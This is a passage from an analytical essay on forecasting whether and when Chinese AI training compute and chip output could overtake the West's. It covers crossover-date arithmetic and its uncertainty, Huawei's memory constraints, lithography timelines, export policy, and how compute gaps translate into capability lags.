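A crossover in effective compute depends on each side's compute growth factor multiplied by its efficiency growth factor. If efficiency grows equally fast on both sides, it cancels out and the results above still hold. For a crossover to happen, China's efficiency growth factor would have to be more than 1.66 times everyone else's on Epoch AI's chosen trend lines, or more than 1.23 times on the lowest-BIC lines. If efficiency grows 2.7x per year elsewhere, China's would have to grow more than about 4.5x or 3.3x per year, respectively.

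The highest ratio worth testing is 1.5. On the chosen lines it isn't enough, because Chinese effective compute would grow 2.9 × 1.5 = 4.35 times as fast as its efficiency elsewhere, against 4.8 times for the others, and the gap would still widen by about 10% a year. On the lowest-BIC lines the Chinese figure is 3.5 × 1.5 = 5.25 against 4.3, and the formula gives

ln 6.5 / (ln 5.25 − ln 4.3) = 1.88 / 0.20 = 9.4 years

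from January 2025, or mid-2034. If Chinese developers also started out three times as efficient, the gap would begin at 2.2x and the crossover would come in late 2028.

These optimistic dates count the same catching-up twice, because they combine 3.5x annual growth in Chinese training compute with an efficiency ratio of 1.5. A constant lag implies that ratio if Chinese compute grows only 3x per year. At 3.5x, a constant lag implies a ratio of about 1.2, and the gap in effective compute stays roughly the same.

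Moonshot's models offer a rough check on the combined growth rate of compute and efficiency for one developer. *Kimi K3* credits new designs and training recipes with making scaling about 2.5x more efficient than for K2, which came out a year earlier. Physical compute rose 3.3x if the number of training tokens stayed the same and 6.9x if it rose to 33 trillion. Effective compute therefore grew between 8x and 17x in the year, a range that includes the historical worldwide rate of 13.5x. Growth at about that rate would keep Moonshot roughly the same distance behind a leader moving at the historical rate.

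### One article, two trends in chips

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared individual Chinese and Western chips for Epoch AI in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processor, had grown about 24% a year in Chinese chips since 2017 and about 13% a year in other chips. They suggested that if this continued, Chinese chips could reach parity as soon as the next generation, although export controls on high-bandwidth memory were an obstacle.

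The crossover formula gives a much later date for the chips they name. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) and Nvidia's B200 has 8, a gap of 2.5x. Then

ln 2.5 / (ln 1.24 − ln 1.13) = 0.916 / 0.093 = 9.9 years

Just reaching the B200's current level would take 4.3 years. Parity within a two-year generation would have required a gap of about 1.2x.

The likely explanation is that the growth rates and the gap come from different chips. Growth of 13% a year is far too low for Nvidia's best products. In the article's table, bandwidth rises from 0.9 TB/s for the V100 in 2017 to 8 TB/s for the B200 in 2024, or 37% a year. Huawei's best chips went from 1.28 TB/s in 2019 to 3.2 TB/s in 2024, or 20% a year. The trends of 24% and 13% probably come from many chips, including cheaper ones with slower memory, and the lines through them may well have been close together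 in 2025. But a crossover date is only valid if the slopes and the gap come from the same set of chips. If both come from the leading chips, the gap widens by 14% a year and there is no future crossover. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's next chip with fast memory, the 950DT, was due at the end of 2026 with 4 TB/s, half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300.

Processing speed has the same problem. Blablová and Rahman write that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025, but their table of leading chips suggests that the gap widened. The speeds below are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

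| Year | Leading Western chip | Chinese chip | Western speed / Chinese | Western bandwidth / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nvidia V100 (125) | Huawei 910A (256) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 (312) | Huawei 910A (256) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 (989) | Huawei 910B (376) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 (989) | Biren BR100 (1,024) | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | Nvidia B200 (2,250) | Huawei 910C (752) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

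If the trend starts from the tenfold gap in 2018, the gap shrinks by 1.19x a year, and the remaining 3x would close around the end of 2031. If it starts from the 910A in 2019, Huawei goes from twice as fast as Nvidia to a third as fast in five years. The ratio then shifts in Nvidia's favor by 1.44x a year, and the crossover formula gives minus three years. This negative result corresponds to a crossover in 2020, when Nvidia overtook Huawei.

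Moving the starting point by one year therefore changes the projection from a crossover in about six years to no crossover. The table lists no leading Chinese chip for 2018, so the tenfold gap must involve a chip much weaker than the 910A. The 910A was also strong in practice. TechInsights reported Huawei's own results, in which the original Ascend 910 trained a standard image classifier 9% faster than the V100. But 2019 is also a favorable starting year for Huawei, because the company later lost its normal access to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and a trend line from 2019 to 2024 averages over that change.

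Including one chip, the Biren BR100, puts China slightly ahead in 2022. But Biren never made it in large quantities, and export restrictions on TSMC wafers kept customers from buying it. A comparison of the compute that developers could use should therefore exclude it, which makes the trend toward a wider gap the better guide. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also infers from the companies' published plans that Huawei is falling further behind.

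Changing the unit of comparison can reverse the lead. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips into one system, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that the Huawei system has almost twice the computing speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Measured per system, the crossover had therefore already happened in 2025. But the Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips and 4.1 times the electricity, so Nvidia's delivers 2.5 times as much computing speed per watt.

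Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at least one hardware generation behind unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time, and to be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. They did not forecast a crossover in compute. Their remark about parity in bandwidth was conditional and concerned one specification, so quoting it alone as a forecast that China will overtake the West would reverse their argument.

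### How a small error becomes decades

Even with consistent data, a crossover date is much less certain than the numbers that go into it, because the formula divides by a small difference between two growth rates. In an invented example, the gap is 8x and the follower's log growth exceeds the leader's by 0.20 a year, with a 90% interval of 0.05 to 0.35. The follower's annual growth factor is then between 1.05 and 1.42 times the leader's.

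| Difference in log growth | Years to crossover |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 42 |

A symmetrical interval for the growth difference produces a lopsided interval for the crossover date. Its early end is about four years before the central estimate and its late end is more than 30 years after it. The usual shortcut for combining errors applies the 75% error in the growth difference directly to the date, which gives 10.4 ± 7.8 years. That range, 2.6 to 18 years, is too early at both ends. An error in the gap matters less. If the true gap were 4x or 16x instead of 8x, the central date would move by about three and a half years.

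If the interval for the growth difference is 0.20 ± 0.25, or −0.05 to 0.45, the crossover comes in 4.6 years at the earliest and has no latest date. The upper end of the interval gives the 4.6 years. As the difference falls towards zero, the crossover date moves later without limit, and below zero the lines never cross. Software that only evaluates the formula at the two ends will give an interval of −42 to 4.6 years, which is wrong and leaves out even the central estimate of ten years.

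The difference between the two growth rates is also more uncertain than either rate. If the errors in the two rates are independent, their variances add, so two log growth rates each known to within 0.15 have a difference known only to within 0.21.

Published intervals can leave out some of the uncertainty. For example, scaling01 gives a 90% range of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027 for when Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's score. That range treats the score of 161 as exact, although scaling01's own interval for it is 158 to 166. Moonshot's score was rising 13.8 points a year, and at that pace a true score of 166 would delay the crossover by more than four months. A single model can also change a slope considerably. Anthropic's trend rises 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18.1 without it.

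### Simulating the date

Simulation deals with these problems because it doesn't require every outcome to be a date. The procedure is:

1. Draw a starting gap and a growth rate for each side at random from their estimated distributions. If the data come from a bootstrap, use the fitted lines from each round.
2. If the follower's growth rate is higher, calculate the crossover date. If it isn't, record "no crossover".
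3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the share of draws with no crossover, and the share that cross by each date of interest.

Inputs that depend on each other have to be drawn together. A draw with fast growth in Chinese compute should have a lower efficiency ratio, for the reason given above. An error in a shared data source should affect both sides in the same draw.

For the invented case, with normally distributed errors in the growth difference and the gap fixed at 8x, the results are as follows.

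| Growth difference (90% interval) | Crossover within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 ± 0.15 | 1% | 47% | 85% | 1% |
| 0.20 ± 0.25 | 8% | 48% | 74% | 9% |

The median is about ten years in both rows, so reporting only the median would hide the difference between them. The average is useless because draws with a growth difference just above zero produce crossovers thousands of years away and can make the average almost any size.

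Applying the same approach to Epoch AI's training-compute trends requires assuming something about their errors. Epoch AI's 2024 fit to language models had a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x per year. If the Chinese and non-Chinese rates are each about that uncertain, and their errors are independent, the growth difference has a standard deviation of 0.37. The central estimates of the difference are −0.50 for the chosen lines and −0.21 for the lowest-BIC lines.

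| | No crossover | Crossover by January 2035 | Crossover later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen lines (2.9x and 4.8x) | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Lowest-BIC lines (3.5x and 4.3x) | 71% | 14% | 15% |

Letting the starting gap vary by a factor of two either way changes these probabilities by less than one percentage point.

The draws with no crossover have to stay in the results. They produce negative numbers or errors, so an analyst might drop them as failed calculations. On the lowest-BIC lines, the remaining 29% of draws have a median crossover in early 2035, and the analyst would report that date even though 71% of all draws have no crossover.

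An analyst who considers the two fits equally plausible can also combine them in one simulation, using each for half of the draws. The analyst could then report: "If the growth rates estimated in January 2025 continue, there is about an 81% chance that Chinese training compute never overtakes that of other countries, and about an 8% chance that it does so by January 2035." The percentages depend on the assumed errors.

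## Checking whether the growth rates can continue

Extending a trend line assumes that the causes of past growth will persist. Huawei's output shows how wrong this assumption can be. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's chips supplied about 180,000 H100e in 2024 and will supply about 880,000 in 2026, which is growth of 2.2x per year. At that rate, they would supply 4.3 million in 2028. But in a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates just under 1 million in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data.

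Much of Huawei's recent growth came from a stockpile of foreign HBM. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China, with compliance required by the end of the month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* for SemiAnalysis, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in those few weeks. China acquired about 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Extending a line fitted through 2025 and 2026 would mean assuming that this one-off purchase could be repeated every year.

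### A forecast from memory supply

Instead of extending a trend, Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei's memory supply would allow it to make:

1. It started with the silicon wafers that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, devotes to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.
2. It gave Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It added a tenth of CXMT's volume from a smaller maker, XMC.
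3. It subtracted losses from defects and allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.
4. It divided the usable memory by the amount each chip needs, then converted the chips to H100e.

CXMT's HBM production is rising so quickly that counting its wafers at the year-end rate and ignoring the five-month delay would have quadrupled the 2026 estimate.

For 2026 Epoch AI also counted Huawei's other sources of memory. The H100e figures below are approximate conversions from the chips' rated speeds.

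| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of this output. The stockpile should run out in 2026, and Huawei's published plans don't include more chips without HBM. If Huawei changed those plans, it could make more chips than the 2028 forecast, but the extra chips would be slow at tasks that move a lot of data.

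With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output is forecast to be roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7x | 9x |
| Total compute | about 200x | about 100x |

CXMT's expansion does the most to narrow the gap, while Nvidia's faster chips widen it. If the gap kept halving every two years, the lines would cross around 2041. But if all of Huawei's production is counted, the gap grows from 26x in 2026 to about 100x in 2028, and the lines never cross. The crossover formula gives opposite results from the same report's figures, depending on whether the starting point includes the stockpile.

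Smuggling wouldn't change the result much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e. That would still be only 11% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible.

Faster chips would help Huawei get more from its memory, but its chips are falling behind Nvidia's too. Nvidia's B300 is rated 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 with 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5x in 2027. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei depends on, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia's next chips use. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips by late 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise density by only about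 20%. Most of the gain would have to come from using larger pieces of silicon or putting more of them in each package, and both make manufacturing failures more likely.

### What a crossover by 2030 would take

Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026 (23 million H100e), against 1.5 million from Huawei. Nvidia's chips are about four times as numerous and each is nearly seven times as powerful, which gives the 26-fold gap in total computing power. To close it in four years, Huawei would need an annual growth factor 26^(1/4) = 2.26 times Nvidia's. The table shows the growth Huawei would need at different rates of growth for Nvidia.

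| Nvidia's growth per year | Growth Huawei needs | Output of each company in 2030 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 5.6x | 900 million |
| 2.1x | 4.7x | 450 million |
| 1.25x | 2.8x | 56 million |
| None | 2.3x | 23 million |

The 2.5x in the top row is the recent growth rate of world chip sales. It looks reasonable for now, since Nvidia's accounts show that its data-centre revenue rose 110% (a factor of 2.1) in the year to October 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Compute can grow faster than revenue because newer chips give more compute per dollar.

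Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Huawei falls short of every row in the table. It assumes that Chinese factories will be processing 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above some analysts' estimate of 1.4 million, and that 30% of those wafers will go to HBM. China would then be starting 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei's output would grow 1.9x to 2.1x per year and reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is less than Nvidia is selling in 2026.

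The top row is also physically hard to believe. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, one year's output of 900 million H100e would need about 1,900 gigawatts (GW), more than half of China's present generating capacity. Better chips would need considerably less power, but growth of 5.6x per year would still reach several such limits well before 2030.

Huawei and Nvidia are only stand-ins for China and the West. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so including its domestic rivals would narrow the gap a little. Including Nvidia's competitors, such as Google, would widen it again.

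### Why the other forecasts differ

The best-known figures for Huawei's computing power come from McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, who put it at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures describe a deliberately generous scenario, though people often quote them as a central forecast. The scenario assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire's median scenario assumes half as many chips each year, which roughly halves the percentages.

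Patel and colleagues forecast that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit China to 250,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei 910Cs in 2026. They estimated that China could produce enough processors for more than 5 million, but each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks. They are sometimes cited for the opposite view, that Huawei could soon make chips by the million.

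| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | about 1% |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | about 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | just under 4% |
| McGuire, generous | 2 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, if memory were unlimited | over 5 million | about 17% |

The shares for Patel and colleagues use Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's output. Even with unlimited memory, Huawei would have made about a sixth as much compute as Nvidia.

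Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's estimate of enough for about 240,000 chips. Their total was too low because they expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei responded to the shortage by designing the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads its input, where slow memory matters less. A forecast based on one scarce input can therefore be too low if engineers find a way to use less of it. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of HBM wafers, so an error in those would affect both forecasts.

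News since September supports caution about CXMT's expansion. The company's latest type of HBM has a yield of 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarised by the Russian site CNews. Tom's Hardware reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised chip prices by 20 to 50% in September, which one would expect if memory were scarce.

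Money is no longer much of an obstacle for CXMT. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 and raised another 66.6 billion yuan in a share sale. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT's capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. Raising its HBM yield from 25% to 70% would also give it 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same wafers, but it could make that gain only once.

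### Power and money

The strongest case for a Chinese lead after 2030 starts with electricity. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 GW, roughly two and a half times the American total. China added 370 to 430 GW in 2024, depending on the source, while *US vs China* puts the American addition at 51 GW. Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which on average run well below capacity, so the amount of electricity generated is a fairer comparison. China generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2024.

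American data centres are already short of power in some places. The latest auction for PJM, a large regional grid, secured 6 GW less than its reliability target required, and Morgan Stanley forecasts a national deficit of 47 GW by 2028. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* reports that some American utilities tell new data centres they will wait years for a connection, while in China connecting is "a non-issue".

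With a shortage of 47 GW, American companies might have to leave chips idle or install them abroad. At the start of 2026, the world's AI data centres used about 30 GW to run about 20 million H100e, or 1.5 kilowatts each. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.4x per year, as it has at the largest sites, an H100e will need about 0.65 kilowatts by mid-2028. The missing 47 GW would then be enough to run about 72 million H100e, nearly three-quarters of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028.

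But China can't use its spare electricity without chips. Huawei's forecast output for 2028 would need only about 2 GW at Horinger's present rate of consumption, and even 18 million H100e in 2030 would need about 38 GW. Goldman Sachs expects China to have around 400 GW of spare capacity by then. More power would add little to Chinese compute this decade, although a power shortage could slow the United States, which is ahead. China's surplus does make the high power use of systems such as Huawei's less of a problem.

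The United States leads China in AI capital spending for now. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* puts American technology companies' AI infrastructure spending since 2022 at more than $865 billion, with another $610 billion planned for 2026, compared with about $67 billion for Chinese companies. The Chinese figure is probably too low because state telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build data centres. Goldman Sachs, which McGuire cites, expects the large American cloud companies to outspend their Chinese competitors nine to one in 2027. Bernstein puts all Chinese AI capital spending that year at $147 billion, less than Amazon's alone, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*.

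Companies that can't get chips have less to spend money on, so low spending isn't a separate reason for slow growth in Chinese AI compute. If the supply of chips improved, Chinese spending could rise quickly.

### The case for a crossover after 2030

Bernstein has published one of the few forecasts with a crossover date. It estimates that China has about a seventh of America's compute and could draw level by 2035. If power shortages hold the United States back, it expects China to have more than three times the American total that year. AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* lists the main assumptions: power additions of more than 500 GW a year, nearly $1 trillion of potential spending on data centres, and domestic chips that improve from about 25% of American efficiency to more than 50%.

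To close a sevenfold gap in nine years, Chinese compute needs an annual growth factor only 1.24 times that of American compute, and American growth may well slow. The Institute for Progress reports that in 2026 customers ordered far more advanced wafers, HBM and packaging than suppliers could make, with some offering double the usual price. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2x per year to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

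But slower world growth doesn't necessarily help China. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of AI compute, measured by data-centre power, will rise only from about 11% to 15% by 2031. China's current share is lower in H100e, at about 5%, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

Even if the memory shortage ends, China will need lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, printing some layers in several passes. China still imports most of its DUV machines.

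The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China could replace foreign lithography machines with its own. ASML's route from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre chips made with the machines in 2020 took 23 years. China's effort began in earnest in 2015 or 2021, depending on the definition, so the same interval gives 2038 or 2044. ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production, so counting from China's 2025 prototype gives 2037 to 2039. For Chinese DUV machines used in 7-nanometre production, the same two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038.

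All of these dates are based on one company's history, and a follower can move faster. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, some of them used to work at ASML, and a state fund has $48 billion to invest in the chip industry. AI could also shorten the research, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But ASML's EUV machines stayed pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines. This slows improvement because toolmakers learn from how their machines perform in working factories.

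China could overtake without EUV by making huge numbers of less efficient chips, if it had enough DUV machines and electricity. Suppose Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic case, while Nvidia makes 100 million, about the same as its forecast for 2028. If Nvidia then grows 1.25x per year, Huawei would have to grow 1.8x per year to catch up in 2035. Each company would then be making about 300 million H100e a year, which for Huawei would be a 20-fold increase in five years. On ASML's timetable, China would only just be learning to mass-produce suitable DUV machines during those years.

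Huawei also hopes to get around the limits of lithography by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. The main difficulty is yield. If 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres work, then at the same defect density only about 12% (0.7^(800/137)) of 800-square-millimetre AI processors will. Both processors in a stack of two must work, which happens 49% of the time for the phone processor but less than 2% of the time for the AI processor. Huawei could use smaller pieces, but would then have to join more of them together.

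In all of these forecasts, the crossover date depends mainly on manufacturing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stays weak, and five or more years later if enforcement becomes strict. A crossover in yearly output by 2030 is very unlikely. A crossover in the mid-2030s is possible, but only if China masters lithography faster than ASML did, or American growth slows far more than Nvidia's current sales suggest.

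### How policy breaks a trend

Some changes in supply depend on government decisions, which neither a fitted line nor a count of factories can predict. The Nvidia H200 is the best recent example. After Washington agreed to allow sales, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% of that total would be legally imported H200s, about 25% would be Huawei chips, and the rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

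The total was 800,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), counting each B300 as about 2.5 H100e, and H200s made up about 480,000 of it. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to start delivering H200s to China in February 2026, but that Beijing had not yet approved any purchases.

The chips were made, but most did not reach mainland China, and about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November. Washington had approved ten buyers. If each had received about 10,000 chips, as several large companies had, the total would be 100,000, about a fifth of the forecast. CNA cites an earlier report that Beijing's approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Chinese critics of the imports worried about depending on a foreign supplier that Washington could cut off at will, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration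 or Autonomy?*.

Nvidia's accounts also show that few of the chips had been sold in China. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in the quarter to October, including the H200 and related chips, before it stopped shipping them (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). If that revenue had covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, far below what an H200 costs.

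| | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Outcome so far or latest estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | about 100,000 or fewer |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| All sources | 800,000 | about 1 million, plus smuggled and other Chinese chips |

Grunewald's forecast of the total was much more accurate than the forecasts of its components because the errors largely cancelled out. Imports fell far short, while Huawei made more than four times as many H100e as expected. The actual total will probably still fall within the forecast's interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e, but H200s will make up at most about a tenth of it instead of the predicted 60%. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce likewise expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market.

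Beijing could still change these figures by letting in the chips from Hong Kong, which would add 600,000 H100e, more than two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that remains legal to export. McGuire had considered a much larger inflow of 3 million H200s in 2026 and calculated that it would exceed what China itself could make in a year until at least 2028.

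The American rule on remote access could instead slow the growth of compute available to Chinese users. The Institute for Progress forecast that they would have 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If the rule holds rented compute at its 2026 level of 1 million, the total would be 7 million. Annual growth would fall from 1.9x to 1.5x, and the doubling time would lengthen from 13 months to about 20.

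Suppose one policy would let 900,000 H200s into China, another would let in only 60,000, and the two are equally likely. The average is 480,000, which neither policy would produce. A simulation should therefore draw the policy first and then the growth rate that goes with it, and the analyst should report a separate crossover date for each policy.

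## What a compute crossover would say about capability

Most people who ask about a crossover date want to know when Chinese models would be as good as Western ones. To answer that, an analyst also has to know how much of a country's compute its leading developer controls, how much of that goes into one model, and how much capability the developer gets from that compute.

### From a national total to one model

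OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is nearly as much as the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in all of China, but only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half. Much of the rest goes to recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers' models, which do not improve a country's best language model.

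The compute gap between leading developers can therefore differ greatly from the national gap. If one Chinese company could use a quarter of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese users, OpenAI would have had 2.4 times as much compute. If it could use only a twentieth, OpenAI would have had 12 times as much. A Chinese developer could match OpenAI's compute long before a national crossover, or remain far behind after one.

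Developers also change how they divide their compute among training, experiments and serving users. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from about 5% to 55%. The 6 × N × D rule counts only pretraining, so a Chinese developer could overtake its American rivals on that measure just because those rivals had moved their chips to post-training.

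Efficiency, which differed by up to 61x between developers in Mertens and colleagues' data, complicates the inference further.

### Turning a compute gap into months

If both sides are equally efficient today, an analyst can convert a gap in training compute into a lag:

lag in months = 12 × ln G / ln (g_compute × g_efficiency)

G is the compute gap, and both growth factors are the leader's. If the leader's training compute grows 4.8x per year and its compute efficiency grows 3x, its effective compute grows 14.4x per year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 12 × ln 10 / ln 14.4 = 10.4 months behind.

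The threefold rate of efficiency growth is an assumption, close to the 2.7x that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining up to 2023. The table shows how long efficiency gains would take to make up a tenfold gap at other rates. The 1.9x rate comes from Patel and Han's experiments with small models, and 28x is a rough upper figure that includes gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning since 2024.

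| Efficiency growth per year | Lag if compute grows 4.8x per year | Lag if compute grows 2.5x per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 months | 30.2 months |
| 1.9x | 12.5 months | 17.7 months |
| 3x | 10.4 months | 13.7 months |
| 10x | 7.1 months | 8.6 months |
| 28x | 5.6 months | 6.5 months |

The same compute gap means a longer lag in months when growth is slower, because the leader took longer to grow tenfold. Growth at the largest developers may soon slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x per year, faster than the world's stock, so OpenAI's share of the total has been rising. If the two largest developers have 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the stock, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow hardly any faster than the stock. A Chinese developer with a tenth of their compute would then be further behind in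 months, even if the gap in compute had not changed.

On Epoch AI's chosen trend lines, the gap in training compute was 8.4x in January 2025, equivalent to 9.6 months of growth in effective compute at 14.4x per year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones in capability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of 14.4^(7/12), or 4.7x. To narrow the gap from 8.4x to 4.7x, Chinese developers would have needed to get about 1.8 times as much out of each unit of compute as American developers did. Distillation alone might account for that, so the compute gap and the capability lag are consistent.

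### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The seven-month average comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

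To calculate the lag on a given day, the researchers take these steps:

1. They find the highest ECI score of any Chinese model released by that day.
2. They find the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal.
3. They take the time between the two days.

At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 1.5 points higher, 146.8, when it came out on 16 April 2025, so the lag on 31 December was eight and a half months. With a slightly wider tolerance, o3 would have counted as equal to Qwen3-Max, and the lag would have been two or three months shorter.

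Uncertainty in the scores matters even more. Qwen3-Max's interval ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which would put it anywhere from about a year behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best American model at the time, to level with it. Models from Moonshot and DeepSeek scored within a point of Qwen3-Max, which makes a lag of a year less likely.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones grows by a day every day until a Chinese model passes another American record. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release is therefore usually shorter than the average over time.

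A gap in ECI points responds faster than a lag in months, because a new American record widens the gap at once, while the lag grows only as time passes. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. (Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.) Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The measured lag was probably shorter than that because the frontier had recently jumped.

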